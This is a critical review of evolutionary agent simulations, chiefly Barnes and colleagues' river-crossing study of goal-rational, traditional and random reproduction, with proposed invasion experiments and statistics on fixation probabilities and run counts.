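Here xᵢ is the activity of cell i. The first term makes activity fade at a rate A of 0.2. Iᵢ is 15 if the cell holds an attractive object, −15 if it holds one to avoid, and 0 otherwise. The last term adds activity from the eight neighbouring cells, weighted by the connections wᵢⱼ. The notation [xⱼ]⁺ means that only positive activity counts.

The network computes a landscape of activity over the grid. An attractive object makes a hill that slopes away in all directions, while an object to avoid makes a pit that affects only its own cell. At each time-step the agent moves to whichever of the eight surrounding cells has the highest activity. An avoided cell passes no activity on, so a river the agent avoids also blocks the slope leading up to the Resource on the far bank. When the sub-goals change, the network computes a new landscape.

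The reactive network, which handles navigation, is ready-made and stays the same in every agent, so navigation does not have to evolve. Stone handling does not have to evolve either. Robinson's animals had an extra output that made them pick things up or put them down, but in the Dilemma an agent automatically picks up a Stone when it steps on one and drops it when it comes next to Water. Barnes made this simplification because learning to handle objects had no bearing on interference between agents.

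An agent has to move at every time-step. If several neighbouring cells tie for the highest activity, it picks one at random, so the same agent can take different routes and get different scores on the same map.

### One successful crossing

Robinson and colleagues describe how their successful animals crossed. Empty-handed animals went to the nearest stone and kept away from the river. Once they had a stone, they headed for the resource and ignored the river, until they reached the bank and put the stone down. Then they went back for another, unless the bridge was complete. Carried over to the Dilemma, a crossing might go like this:

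| Situation | Resources | Stones | Water | What the agent does | Payoff so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty-handed | 1 | 1 | −1 | Collects the near Resource | 0.5 |
| Empty-handed | 1 | 1 | −1 | Goes to a Stone and picks it up | 0.5 |
| Carrying | 1 | 0 | 0 | Heads for the far Resource and drops the Stone at the river | 0.4 |
| Empty-handed, bridge half built | 1 | 1 | −1 | Fetches a second Stone | 0.4 |
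| Carrying, bridge half built | 1 | 0 | 0 | Drops the Stone in the same cell | 0.2 |
| Empty-handed, bridge complete | 1 | 1 | −1 | Crosses and collects the far Resource | 0.7 |

The outputs in the last row are the same as in the first, yet the agent now crosses a river it used to avoid because the landscape has changed. Activity from the far Resource can flow through the gap that the bridge makes, and the agent, standing right beside the gap, moves toward the higher activity. The agent never plans the whole crossing, and it doesn't need to remember how far it has got, because the Stone it carries and the state of the river show its progress.

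The Water column is the hard part, because an agent has to avoid the river when empty-handed and approach it when carrying a Stone. Both responses depend on the same few hidden neurons, so a mutation that makes the agent more likely to approach the river with a Stone can also make it walk in without one. Robinson and colleagues suspected a similar problem in their own agents, which seemed to lose their ability to solve the easy map as they began to pick up stones. *Behavioural Plasticity Can Help Evolving Agents in Dynamic Environments* (Barnes, Ekárt and colleagues, 2021) calls the task multi-stage because an agent has to pass through several states and behave differently in each.

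A second agent can upset this sequence. It starts in the bottom right corner and moves after the first agent, which starts in the top left. The two cannot enter the same cell, they use the same Stones, and each one's Resources are obstacles to the other. None of the six inputs detects the other agent, but when it drops a Stone in the river, the input for a half-built bridge switches on wherever the first agent is. An agent that evolved alone would then face a half-built bridge before it had picked up its first Stone, a situation it had never been in.

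Barnes and colleagues kept the grid layout fixed, whereas Robinson's team scattered the stones and traps at random for each tournament. Robinson's animals could also cope with a new map on which a wall of traps moved and blocked their path halfway across the river. The agents in the Dilemma have nearly the same design, so Barnes and colleagues expect that they could handle changing layouts too, but these experiments don't test this.

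### How the agents evolve

A run starts with a population of 25 agents with random weights. In each generation, the program draws three of them at random and gives each up to 500 time-steps in the grid. A trial ends early if the agent drowns or collects both Resources. The program then removes the worst of the three and replaces it with an offspring of the other two.

The offspring inherits its weights in blocks. Each block has a 95% chance of coming whole from one parent, chosen at random, and otherwise combines both parents' versions by crossover. The program then adds a small random number to every weight, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero. The article *Beyond Goal-Rationality* and the thesis differ on two small details that anyone repeating the experiment would need. A block is one neuron's weights in the article and a whole layer's in the thesis. The article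 also gives the mutation size as a variance of 0.01, which would make the standard deviation 0.1, while the thesis writes σ = 0.01, and σ usually denotes a standard deviation.

A generation here is a smaller step than in biology because it replaces only one agent in 25. Over 500,000 generations, this amounts to replacing the whole population 20,000 times. The program removes only the worst of three agents, so an agent that has evolved the ability to cross is fairly safe among agents that have not. The program can still remove it if a random move goes badly or if a partner's behaviour turns its own into a mistake.

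### Three ways to make offspring

Barnes and colleagues use Weber's terms for different ways of filling the empty place after a tournament:

- In the goal-rational condition, the newcomer is always an offspring of the two better agents.
- In the traditional condition, this happens 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, the newcomer gets the median of the whole population's values for each weight in the deliberative network.
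- In the random condition, it also happens 90% of the time, and the other 10% of the time the newcomer gets random weights.

The traditional and random conditions are therefore also mostly goal-rational, and Barnes describes both as blends. Once an agent exists, it picks its moves the same way in every condition. She calls the ordinary algorithm goal-rational because the offspring of winners are likely to inherit what made their parents score well, and she thinks this is true of evolutionary algorithms in general. The "others" that traditional action takes into account are the members of the agent's own population, not the partner it meets at the river.

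If five agents have weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and −0.9 for the same connection, the median is 0.3, while the outlier pulls the mean down to 0.06. A newcomer with median weights therefore resembles the bulk of the population rather than the outliers. But an agent that has just worked out how to build a bridge has no more influence on the median than one that drowns, so the newcomer will inherit bridge-building only after it has become common.

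Taking the median of each weight separately can fail for neural networks, because two agents can behave identically with very different weights, for example if their hidden neurons have swapped roles. The resulting network may then combine mismatched weights and behave like none of the agents it came from. Barnes is aware that many sets of weights can produce the same behaviour, and chose the median as a simple way to establish shared behaviour across them. It should work best when the agents already have similar weights, which is probably common in a population of 25 where offspring differ only slightly from their parents.

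Barnes and colleagues had used 10% in 2019, and they tried other proportions in preliminary tests. Below 10% they saw little effect, because the newcomers had too little time to influence the population and traditions were hard to form and maintain. At 20% or 30% the population became saturated and lost diversity, which made it harder for evolution to explore. For the random condition, theyAlso argue that adding more newcomers with random weights makes the whole procedure more like random search. These are sensible reasons for a compromise, but the best proportion of medians may not be the best proportion of random agents, so any difference between the two conditions has been shown only at 10%.

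### The runs

The first of the study's two parts follows a few agents closely. Ten agents evolved alone for 500,000 generations under the goal-rational condition. Barnes and colleagues then placed them in ten random pairs for another 500,000 generations with evolution switched off, to see how agents that could already cross the river would cope with another agent present. They also formed 30 random pairs from the same ten agents and let each pair evolve together for 1,500,000 generations, once under the goal-rational condition and once under the traditional one.

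The second part is the main comparison. It crosses the three conditions with two settings, alone and in pairs, and has 100 runs for each of the six combinations:

| Setting | Conditions | Runs per condition | Generations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Goal-rational, traditional, random | 100 | 500,000 |
| In pairs | Goal-rational, traditional, random | 100 | 1,500,000 |

Each of the six sets has 100 runs, far more than the 15 or so that Eiben and Schoenauer describe as typical. Barnes and colleagues call these 100 agents, but each "agent", such as "Agent A", is an evolving population of 25. All six sets begin from the same 100 random starting points, so the researchers can compare each population with itself under another condition, and a lucky or unlucky start doesn't favour any of the three kinds of action.

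In the paired runs, each agent gets a randomly generated partner that evolves in a separate population, and offspring never cross between the two. Barnes analyses only the agent that starts in the top left corner, to allow comparison with agents that evolve alone and start in the same corner.

The paired runs are three times as long because Barnes and colleagues expected evolution to be harder with a partner, and because the effects of interference tend to appear only over a long time. The extra length does not harm comparisons between conditions within one setting, but it complicates comparisons between the two settings, because paired agents had both a partner and an extra million generations.

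Each run also keeps to one condition throughout, so populations with and without traditional action never compete for the same places. The design can therefore show how well a population does under each condition, but not whether one way of producing offspring would displace another.

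## Results when two agents share an environment

Two agents at the river can help or hinder each other even though neither can detect the other. Barnes calls both effects interference. She also cites an extreme case that the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi calls dependence, in which an agent can no longer reach its goal through its own actions alone. Several agents at the river seem to have become dependent in this sense.

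### Successful agents meet for the first time

All ten of the agents that first evolved alone, labelled A to J, became able to cross the river. Barnes and colleagues show three of the pairs they then formed with evolution switched off, all involving Agent B:

- With H, B exploited its partner. It crossed bridges that H had paid for, and its average score rose above what it had earned alone.
- With G, B became less predictable. Barnes describes this pair in her text as achieving their goals much as they had alone, but her caption for the same graph has B often failing.
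- With F, B could not achieve its goal.

In all three pairs, B's partner did about as well as it had alone. So the same agent could do better than before or fail completely, depending on its partner. Barnes suggests that an agent in B's position may keep putting Stones in the river, or even walk into the water. Either would explain a low score.

B had no memory and could not learn, so it could only repeat responses that had evolved at a river no other agent touched. A goal-directed agent, in the sense used for the experiments on rats, should be able to adjust when its actions stop having their usual results, and B's success alone was no evidence that it could.

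### Pairs that kept evolving

Exploitation was the most common result in the 30 pairs that Barnes and colleagues allowed to keep evolving. At least one agent in every pair lost the ability to achieve its goals alone.

Agents B and F had the most turbulent history. Barnes divides it into four phases:

| Phase | Agent B | Agent F |
|---|---|---|
| Up to generation 500,000 | Loses the ability to achieve its goal | Scores 0.7 or more most of the time |
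| 500,000 to 900,000 | Moves between 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 | Scores 0.9 or more most of the time |
| After that | Shares the work | Shares the work |
| At the end | Stops placing Stones and crosses F's bridge | Builds the whole bridge itself |

In the second phase, B placed one Stone whether it scored 0.4 or 0.9. It scored 0.9 when there was a finished bridge to cross and 0.4 when it collected only the near Resource.

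Agents D and G cooperated for about the first 150,000 generations. G then alternated between placing one Stone and placing none, while D alternated between sharing the work and building alone. In the end D always built its own bridge, and G lost the ability to build and came to exploit D. Barnes thinks G was too unpredictable for cooperation to benefit D.

Two agents can also fail together, as D and F did. Early on, they occasionally exploited each other, but neither built bridges reliably enough for the other to depend on them. Both agents' scores fell to 0.5, the score for collecting only the near Resource. D then evolved to build bridges again, and F exploited it.

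In the traditional condition, a tenth of newcomers receive the population's median weights. When B was paired with F, it failed for a much shorter time than without tradition, and the two ended up sharing the work at 0.9 each. D and G cooperated for longer. D and F briefly cooperated instead of failing together, and reached the same exploitative arrangement sooner. Tradition made little difference for E and F.

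Agents J and C did worse for a while under the traditional condition. C came to rely on J's bridges, J stopped building them, and both agents were stuck at 0.5 for around 100,000 generations. This did not happen under the goal-rational condition. Barnes and colleagues call the collapse anomalous and say that traditional action enabled the agents to recover from it. But if they attribute the recovery to traditional action, they should arguably attribute the collapse to it too. The graphs compare one run of a pair with another, and Eiben and Schoenauer warned that single runs prove very little. These runs show what can happen between two agents, but they are much weaker evidence of the effects of traditional action.

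### How an exploiter loses the ability to build a bridge

Barnes says that exploiters "forget" how to interact with Stones. No individual agent forgets anything here, because its weights are fixed for life. The payoffs suggest how a population can lose the skill:

1. Suppose the partner reliably builds the whole bridge. An agent then scores highest, at 1.0, if it places no Stones, so selection favours agents that leave the Stones alone.
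2. Once the population no longer places Stones, mutations that would spoil bridge-building cost nothing and can build up.
3. If the partner stops building, the exploiter's score drops to 0.5. To get back to 0.7 on its own, the population has to evolve nearly the whole sequence again.

The partner doesn't need to be very reliable for this to start. Let q be the probability that it builds the whole bridge, and suppose that it otherwise places nothing. The average payoffs are then:

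- No Stones: 1.0 × q + 0.5 × (1 − q) = 0.5 + 0.5q
- One Stone: 0.9 × q + 0.4 × (1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.5q
- Two Stones: 0.7

Placing no Stones is better than building alone once q exceeds 0.4. Placing one Stone is 0.1 worse than placing none, however reliable the partner is. Sharing the work is the best response only if the partner often places exactly one Stone, so cooperation requires both populations to start placing one Stone at the same time and keep doing so. These comparisons are only a rough guide, because agents compete in tournaments of three and not on their long-run averages, but they fit the way B and F, and D and G, drifted from cooperation into exploitation.

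The evidence that exploiters lose the ability to build bridges is indirect. A score of 1.0 shows that an agent placed no Stones when a bridge was already there, but not that it would be unable to build one if it had to. The long collapse of J and C suggests that C could not quickly replace the bridges it had relied on, but none of the experiments put an exploiter back in an environment alone. This would be easy to test by switching evolution off, removing the partner and counting how often the exploiter crosses the river.

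Still, the payoffs alone show that when two agents share an environment, a higher score doesn't necessarily reflect greater ability. An agent gets the study's highest score by crossing a bridge the other agent built, and it may be able to do less than an agent that scores 0.7.

### One hundred pairs from random starting points

The agents in these pairs had all evolved alone first. In the main comparison, Barnes and colleagues instead started from random weights and evolved 100 pairs under each condition for 1,500,000 generations. The table gives the final fitness of the best agent in the population that starts in the top left corner, Barnes's breakdown of how these agents succeeded, and how long each population spent achieving the goal.

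| | Goal-rational | Traditional | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness | 0.676 | 0.669 | 0.870 |
| Median fitness | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Built the bridge alone (0.7) | 23 | 20 | 42 |
| Shared the work (0.9) | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Exploited the partner (1.0) | 22 | 25 | 54 |
| Failed (below 0.7) | 50 | 54 | 0 |
| Mean generations achieving the goal | 562,381 | 550,338 | 1,488,840 |
| Median generations achieving the goal | 20,035 | 801 | 1,493,578 |

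The mean fitness under the goal-rational condition describes almost no actual run. If all 50 failures scored 0.5, the mean is

(23 × 0.7 + 5 × 0.9 + 22 × 1.0 + 50 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.676

which is exactly the reported figure. The same sum works for the traditional condition. So the failures are very probably populations that collected the near Resource and never got any further. The goal-rational median of 0.6 isn't the score of any run either. It lies halfway between the 50th score, 0.5, and the 51st, 0.7. Four more failures under the traditional condition are enough to pull the median down to 0.5, so the gap between the two medians is much less important than it looks.

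All 100 populations in the random condition succeeded, and their fitness advantage over each of the other conditions was large and highly significant (p < 0.00000001). The least successful random population achieved the goal in 1,430,421 generations, or 95% of its run. In the goal-rational condition, a quarter of the populations spent 17 generations or fewer achieving the goal, while another quarter spent more than 1.2 million. Barnes found no significant difference between the goal-rational and traditional conditions in time spent achieving the goal (p = 0.94).

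Cooperation was rare everywhere, occurring in no more than 5 pairs in 100. Barnes attributes this to the risk of relying on an unpredictable partner, and the payoffs above are consistent with that explanation.

She also notes that more than twice as many agents achieved the goal in pairs as alone, 50 against 23 under the goal-rational condition. This doesn't mean that a partner makes bridge-building easier to evolve, because a pair has two populations that might evolve it, and either can carry the other across. If each had the same 23% chance as a population evolving alone, at least one would succeed in 1 − 0.77² = 41% of pairs. The paired runs also lasted three times as long, which could easily account for the rest of the increase. Both alone and in pairs, 23 of the 100 goal-rational populations ended up building the whole bridge themselves.

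### Three measures of volatility

Final scores leave out how a population got there, and Barnes and colleagues care about that too. An engineer may prefer a system that performs acceptably all the time to one that alternates between excellent and useless. They therefore measured volatility in the best fitness of each population, in three ways:

- The standard deviation over time measures how widely the scores spread around their mean during a run. They borrowed it from financial forecasting.
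- The cumulative absolute change adds up the size of every rise and fall from one generation to the next.
- The count of changes is the number of times the score differs from that of the generation before.

In a made-up example, a population's best fitness over five generations is 0.5, 0.7, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.7. The mean is 0.6, and the squared deviations sum to 0.08. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of generations, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.14. The absolute changes between generations are 0.2, 0, 0.3 and 0.3, so the cumulative change is 0.8 and the count of nonzero changes is 3.

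Two other made-up populations show what the measures leave out:

| Best fitness in five generations | Standard deviation | Cumulative change | Count of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.7, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.8 | 3 |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.3 | 2 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second population has the same scores as the first in a different order, so its standard deviation is just as high, even though it improves steadily and never declines. The third never achieves the goal, yet it does best on all three measures. Low volatility is therefore a good sign only in a population that is already doing well, and about half the populations in the goal-rational and traditional conditions were not doing well.

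### Does tradition make evolution steadier?

These are the mean volatilities in the paired runs. The last two columns compare the goal-rational and traditional conditions.

| Measure | Goal-rational | Traditional | Random | Two-sided p | Effect size r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation over time | 0.059 | 0.042 | 0.039 | 0.046 | 0.20 |
| Cumulative absolute change | 38 | 27 | 1,002 | 0.192 | 0.13 |
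| Count of changes | 150 | 64 | 4,556 | 0.098 | 0.17 |

Barnes and colleagues claim that traditional action significantly reduces volatility without sacrificing fitness. All three means are lower under the traditional condition, and the count falls by more than half. However, a few extreme runs dominate these means. The median number of changes is 10 under the goal-rational condition and 7.5 under the traditional one. From the outliers that Barnes and colleagues list, 13 of the 100 goal-rational runs produced about four-fifths of all the changes in that condition. (This takes their figure of 936.54 changes per outlier as a mean. They label it a median, but the median of 13 whole numbers can't be 936.54.)

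The study used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is robust to extreme runs. The test pairs populations that began from the same weights under the two conditions and ranks the differences between them by size, so an enormous difference counts for only a little more than a large one. The effect size r is the test's z-score divided by the square root of the number of runs. For the standard deviation, r is 2.00/10 = 0.20. By convention, 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large, so all three effects are small.

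Only the standard deviation has a two-sided p-value below 0.05, and only just. Testing three measures makes it more likely that at least one will produce such a result by chance. The simplest correction divides the threshold by three, to 0.017, and all three p-values are well above that. Barnes and colleagues get a second significant result, for the count of changes, from a one-sided test, which checks only whether the goal-rational condition is more volatile. The one-sided p-values are 0.023 for the standard deviation, 0.096 for the cumulative change and 0.049 for the count, all above the corrected threshold. The correction is rather strict because the three measures overlap. But researchers should use a one-sided test only if they had reason to choose the direction in advance, and Barnes and colleagues tested both directions.

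On these figures, fitness changed less often under the traditional condition than under the goal-rational one, but the average change was larger. Dividing the cumulative change by the number of changes gives 27.2/64.4 = 0.42 under the traditional condition and 38.3/150 = 0.26 under the goal-rational one. Barnes also writes that fitness changes less often and by smaller amounts under the traditional condition, but only the total change over a run is smaller on average.

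Part of the difference in volatility could come from failed runs, since four more populations failed under the traditional condition and a population that stays at 0.5 for most of its run has very little volatility. Comparing only the runs that achieved the goal would help separate steadier success from more frequent stagnation.

The claim about fitness is better supported. The means differ by 0.007, and the difference is not significant (p = 0.84). This doesn't prove that the two conditions are equally good, because a rough 95% interval for the effect of tradition, ignoring the pairing of the runs, extends from a loss of about 0.06 to a gain of about 0.05. A large loss of fitness is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

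Tradition may well make evolution slightly steadier when agents share a river. The effect has the same direction on all three measures, and copying the population's median could plausibly damp sudden changes. But this hypothesis still needs to be tested on new runs, with one measure chosen in advance.

The random condition differs clearly from the other two in cumulative change and in the number of changes. Barnes calls it a "high risk, high reward" strategy and warns that its agents may fail for long periods if they cannot depend on their partners. But in these runs, the random populations were by far the most dependable at reaching the far bank, succeeding in 99% of generations on average. Their scores changed often, but any failures were either rare or brief.

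### Why a partner unsettles evolution

When an agent evolves alone, the river stays the same from one generation to the next. A set of weights that works now will still work later, apart from bad luck with random moves. With a partner, the agent's score also depends on the other population's weights, which are also evolving.

The end of B and F's cooperation shows how evolution in each population can change the scores available to the other. While each placed one Stone, both scored 0.9. Then B's population began to stop placing its Stone, and F's score for placing one fell to 0.4. F could now do better by building the whole bridge for 0.7, and its population evolved to do so. This raised B's score for placing no Stones to 1.0, so B had even less reason to contribute.

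One population's volatility therefore partly reflects changes in the other. An exploiter's score can fall from 1.0 to 0.5 because its partner has stopped building. An agent that builds its own bridge depends much less on its partner, since by the payoff table it gets 0.7 whatever its partner does. Exploiters' dependence on their partners may be one reason the random condition, with 54 exploiters, had so many changes.

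Barnes concludes that agents experience more volatility when they share an environment than when they are alone. That is very likely true, but the size of the difference is uncertain because the paired runs were three times as long. The goal-rational mean of 150 changes comes to 50 per 500,000 generations, still about nine times the mean for goal-rational populations that evolved alone. This assumes changes occur at a steady rate, and the history of B and F gives little reason to think they do. Measuring the paired populations at generation 500,000 would give a fairer comparison.

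### Is goal-rational action enough?

In the abstract of their 2020 article, Barnes and colleagues challenge the assumption that "goal-rationality is sufficient for achieving goals in shared environments." But in her thesis a year later, Barnes concludes from the same experiments that goal-rationality *is* sufficient for achieving goals in a social environment, and that the benefit of traditional action is lower volatility.

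The thesis fits the data better. Half the goal-rational populations achieved the goal with a partner present, so goal-rational reproduction can be enough. It isn't sufficient in the sense of working every time, but neither is the traditional condition, which had slightly more failures. The partner's presence doesn't clearly explain the failures, because goal-rational populations failed even more often alone. A stronger reason not to rely on goal-rational reproduction is that no populations failed in the random condition, which replaced a tenth of the ordinary offspring with agents that had random weights. This suggests that the failures came from too little variation in the population, which has little to do with being social.

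In the thesis, Barnes also presents the experiments as challenging the assumption that goal-rationality is *necessary* in shared environments. The experiments can't settle that question, because the traditional and random conditions were mostly goal-rational too.

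## What would count as a test of selection for goal-directed action

Selection can favour a trait only if agents differ in it and pass the difference on to their offspring. In the river-crossing study, the kind of action is not such a trait. Every agent has the same network for choosing sub-goals, and the 10% chance that a new agent is built from medians is a setting of the program. An agent built from medians doesn't inherit a tendency to copy others, and its offspring are no more likely than any other agent's to be built from medians, so there is no lineage of traditional agents that could grow or die out. Even if there were, it would never compete with a rival lineage, because each population is run under only one condition.

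A median newcomer may not behave like a typical member of its population. Suppose three agents are all attracted to Resources, but each passes the signal through a different hidden neuron. The table gives the weight on the connections into and out of each neuron.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Response to Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Attraction |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Attraction |
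| Agent 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Attraction |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 0 | No attraction |

The median of 2, 0 and 0 is 0, so no signal passes and the newcomer isn't attracted to Resources, although all three agents are. Close relatives will seldom differ this much, but a researcher who wants to call the newcomers traditional should first run them and compare their behaviour with the other agents'.

Barnes and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that they put social action into the evolutionary process, and their main claim is about whether goal-rationality is sufficient. They don't claim that selection favours agents that pursue goals, so their study isn't flawed for being unable to show it. But it would be a mistake to read "random action did best" as a finding about creatures that act at random.

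The random condition matters for designing a better test. Among populations that evolved alone, all 100 in the random condition ended with a fitness of 0.7, compared with 23 of 100 in the goal-rational condition. The two conditions differed only in how offspring were produced, and an effect that large could easily hide or mimic an advantage of pursuing goals.

### A fairer contest

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether selection favours the seeker, which predicts where its moves will lead, over the reflex creature, which turns towards the stronger smell. The experiment could go like this:

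1. One gene decides whether a creature is a seeker or a reflex creature, and offspring inherit it.
2. Both types get the same sensors, the same memory and the same number of weights that can evolve.
3. Prediction costs energy, and the researcher repeats the experiment at several prices.
4. Each type first evolves by itself until it stops improving.
5. The researcher puts one seeker into a population of reflex creatures and, in separate runs, one reflex creature into a population of seekers. The type gene doesn't mutate in these runs.
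6. As a control, the researcher adds a newcomer that differs from the residents only in a label with no effect.
7. The surviving seekers take the devaluation test, to check that they still act on expected outcomes.

Step 5 is an invasion experiment, which has to test whether each type can invade a population of the other. In the invented field of seekers and copiers, a lone copier among seekers got 9 units of food while its neighbours got 8, so copiers could invade. A lone seeker among copiers would get 8 while its neighbours got about 3, so seekers could invade too. A researcher who tested only one of these invasions would conclude that the invading type wins. If each type can invade the other, the two will probably coexist. If neither can, whichever type was there first stays.

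Equal capacity is hard to arrange because two creatures can have equally many weights while one uses far more computation per move. Each type also evolves separately first, so that the reflex creature has a fair chance to find the best reflex. The task must also be one where prediction can help. *Evolving Minimalistic Control for Complex Behavior* describes a simulated environment with two states, in which purely reactive agents were expected to fall short. Many of the evolved networks had no hidden units, which suggested that the task was too easy. A contest in such an environment would mostly measure the drawbacks of prediction.

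The penalty on seekers needs justification, because a researcher can make them lose by setting it high enough. Biology at least supports having one. In *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments*, Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2025) start from the hypothesis that larger brains evolved because they help animals survive in changing conditions, and weigh this against the extra energy that larger brains use. Since nobody knows the right penalty for a simulated creature, the most useful result would be the highest penalty at which seekers still invade.

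Equal mutation rates don't guarantee equal exploration. A small change to a seeker's goal can alter everything it does, while the same change to one weight of a reflex may alter a single turn. The researcher should measure how much offspring's behavior differs from their parents' in each type, and adjust the mutations until the differences are similar. Any random immigrants should also arrive at the same rate in both types.

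### How many runs it would take

Let p be the share of seekers in the population, w₁ the average number of offspring of a seeker and w₂ that of a reflex creature. The average over everyone is w̄ = p·w₁ + (1 − p)·w₂. After one generation the share of seekers is p·w₁/w̄, so it has changed by

Δp = p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₂)/w̄

Suppose seekers have 10% more offspring, so that w₁ = 1.1 and w₂ = 1. When half the population are seekers, their share rises by 0.25 × 0.1/1.05 = 0.024 in a generation. When one creature in a population of 25 is a seeker, the share rises by 0.0384 × 0.1/1.004 = 0.0038, or about a tenth of a creature. If chance played no part, seekers would go from 4% to 50% in about 33 generations.

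But chance does play a part, and with one seeker it matters more than the advantage. A single creature can easily leave no offspring, and then the experiment is over. For a population of N in which each creature carries one copy of its genome (a haploid population) and everyone is replaced at once, the standard approximation for the probability that one mutant's descendants take over is

(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

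where s is the advantage. With s = 0.1 and N = 25, this is 0.181/0.993, or about 18%. A mutant with no advantage takes over in 1 run out of 25, or 4%, because every creature is equally likely to become the ancestor of the whole population. So a 10% advantage still fails in more than four runs out of five.

The probability is lower if the program replaces one creature at a time, as the river-crossing program does. If it chooses parents in proportion to fitness and deaths at random, the probability is (1 − 1/1.1)/(1 − 1/1.1²⁵), or about 10%. The probability is lower because some creatures live much longer than others by luck, so their numbers of offspring vary more.

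Suppose the researcher does 15 runs. With an 18% chance in each, there is a 5% probability that the better type never takes over at all. With a 4% chance in each, there is a 46% probability that a useless label takes over at least once. Fifteen runs are therefore far too few. To have an 80% chance of telling two rates a and b apart at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

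runs of each kind. For 18% against 4%, n is about 75. For 10% against 4%, it is about 280. The 100 runs per condition in the river-crossing study would be enough in the first case but not in the second.

Suppose the researcher tests five penalties for prediction, with each type invading the other, and does 75 runs of each combination plus 75 control runs for each type of resident. That makes 900 runs, but they are short, because a run ends when one type has disappeared. In a population of 25, this usually takes well under 100 turnovers, whereas a single solitary run in the river-crossing study lasted 20,000 turnovers. Evolving good seekers and good reflex creatures beforehand would probably take much longer than the contest.

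A larger population would help more than extra runs. With 1,000 creatures, the mutant with a 10% advantage still takes over in about 18% of runs when the whole population is replaced at once, but the useless label takes over in only 0.1%. In 30 runs, the better type would almost certainly take over at least once, while the label would have about a 3% chance of doing so. Starting with five seekers among 25 creatures also reduces the number of runs needed, but this tests something slightly different because the seekers can meet one another from the start.

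All of this assumes that the advantage stays the same as the type spreads, and that 10% means 10% more offspring, not a 10% higher score. In the river-crossing program, a slightly higher score can help a type as much as a much higher one, because the program removes only the worst of the three agents it draws. Suppose one type always scores 0.51 and the other 0.50. The program then removes a member of the better type only when all three agents belong to it, and another member replaces the one removed. Once the first such agent appears, its type can't become less common, and if the scores are free of noise, it takes over in every run, just as it would with a score of 1.0. With this kind of selection, researchers can't infer w₁ and w₂ from the scores and have to count offspring.

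### Fitness that nobody writes down

In the river simulation, an agent achieves its goal when its fitness reaches 0.7. Because goal achievement is defined by fitness, a correlation between the two would not show that selection favors goal-directed action. The same problem affects any experiment in which the researcher scores agents for reaching the goal they are supposed to have. It would be more informative to find that agents that pursued food had more descendants in a simulation where agents could also reproduce without pursuing anything.

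Pichler and Cañamero (2007) built a world of this kind in *An Evolving Ecosystems Approach to Generating Complex Agent Behaviour*. Their circular agents move around a square arena with energy sources and obstacles. One output of each agent's network moves energy from the store the agent lives on to a separate reproduction store. When the reproduction store reaches a threshold, a mutated copy of the agent appears nearby. An agent that runs out of energy dies. No formula ranks the agents. The program intervenes only when fewer than 15 agents are left, by adding random ones.

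Thinking also uses energy in this world. Every neuron and connection in an agent's network uses energy that the agent could otherwise put into offspring, and neurons use more when they are active. A seeker would have to gain back the energy its predictions use, so the researcher wouldn't need to subtract a penalty for them from a score.

Evolution started in all six arenas. Early agents found energy by accident as they circled around. Later ones slowed down near a source, and the most sophisticated circled in and then rotated on the spot at its centre. Under some other conditions, agents evolved that hardly moved and waited for energy to come to them, which was possible because the sources occasionally moved. Scoring agents on collecting food would have hidden how well doing nothing can work.

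Some agents also chased others. The energy sensor responds to the contents of another agent's reproduction store, so an agent with a full store gives off the same kind of signal as food. When the agent being chased reproduced, its store emptied and the pursuer wandered off. A reflex that follows the energy signal would produce the same behavior as a loss of interest. Emergent fitness solves the problem of scoring the goal, but finding out whether the survivors have one would still require the devaluation test.

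Emergent fitness doesn't remove the experimenter from the design either. Pichler and Cañamero concede that their agents don't copy themselves, so some criterion for reproduction remains. They also chose how much energy a neuron uses and how fast food grows back. Different choices could favour seekers or reflexes, just as a different fitness function could. For a first experiment, a written fitness function may even be better, because the researcher can control the advantage and check the arithmetic. An experiment with emergent fitness could then test whether the result holds when survival depends on many things at once.

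### Decision procedures that compete

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) comes closer to the required design than the river-crossing study, because its agents inherit a way of deciding and compete for places in one population. It compares two theories of rational choice, causal decision theory (CDT) and functional decision theory (FDT). A CDT agent picks the act with the best consequences, treating other agents' choices as fixed. An FDT agent reasons as if it were choosing the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including in other agents of its own type.

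The agents meet in pairs and play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 10 and the other gets 1. Before choosing, each agent receives a signal of its opponent's type that is right 90% of the time. CDT agents always defect. FDT agents cooperate when the signal indicates an FDT opponent and is likely enough to be right, because they expect an agent of the same type to make the same choice. A third type always cooperates. With equal numbers of each type, the average payoffs in the first generation are 6.8 for FDT agents, 6.1 for CDT agents and 3.1 for the agents that always cooperate.

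Each population has 10,000 agents. In every generation, 1% of agents reproduce, 1% die, and 0.1% change to a random type. Agents with high payoffs are more likely to reproduce, and those with low payoffs are more likely to die. FDT came to dominate when all types started in equal numbers, and it also dominated in six runs with random payoffs. When the signal was right at most 60% of the time, cooperating was never worthwhile for FDT agents, so they defected like everyone else and had no advantage.

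Topper then started a population with 90% CDT agents, and FDT still won. He concludes that CDT is vulnerable to invasion and FDT is not. But when he switched mutation off, the ratio stayed at about 9 to 1. He reports that FDT agents began to cooperate with one another only when the two types were about equally common. Until then they defected and earned the same as CDT agents, so w₁ = w₂ and Δp was zero. Mutation assigns types at random, which tends to increase the share of the rarer ones, and it seems to have raised FDT's share until selection began to favor it. A control type that always defected but was counted separately from CDT would have shown how much of the rise was due to mutation alone.

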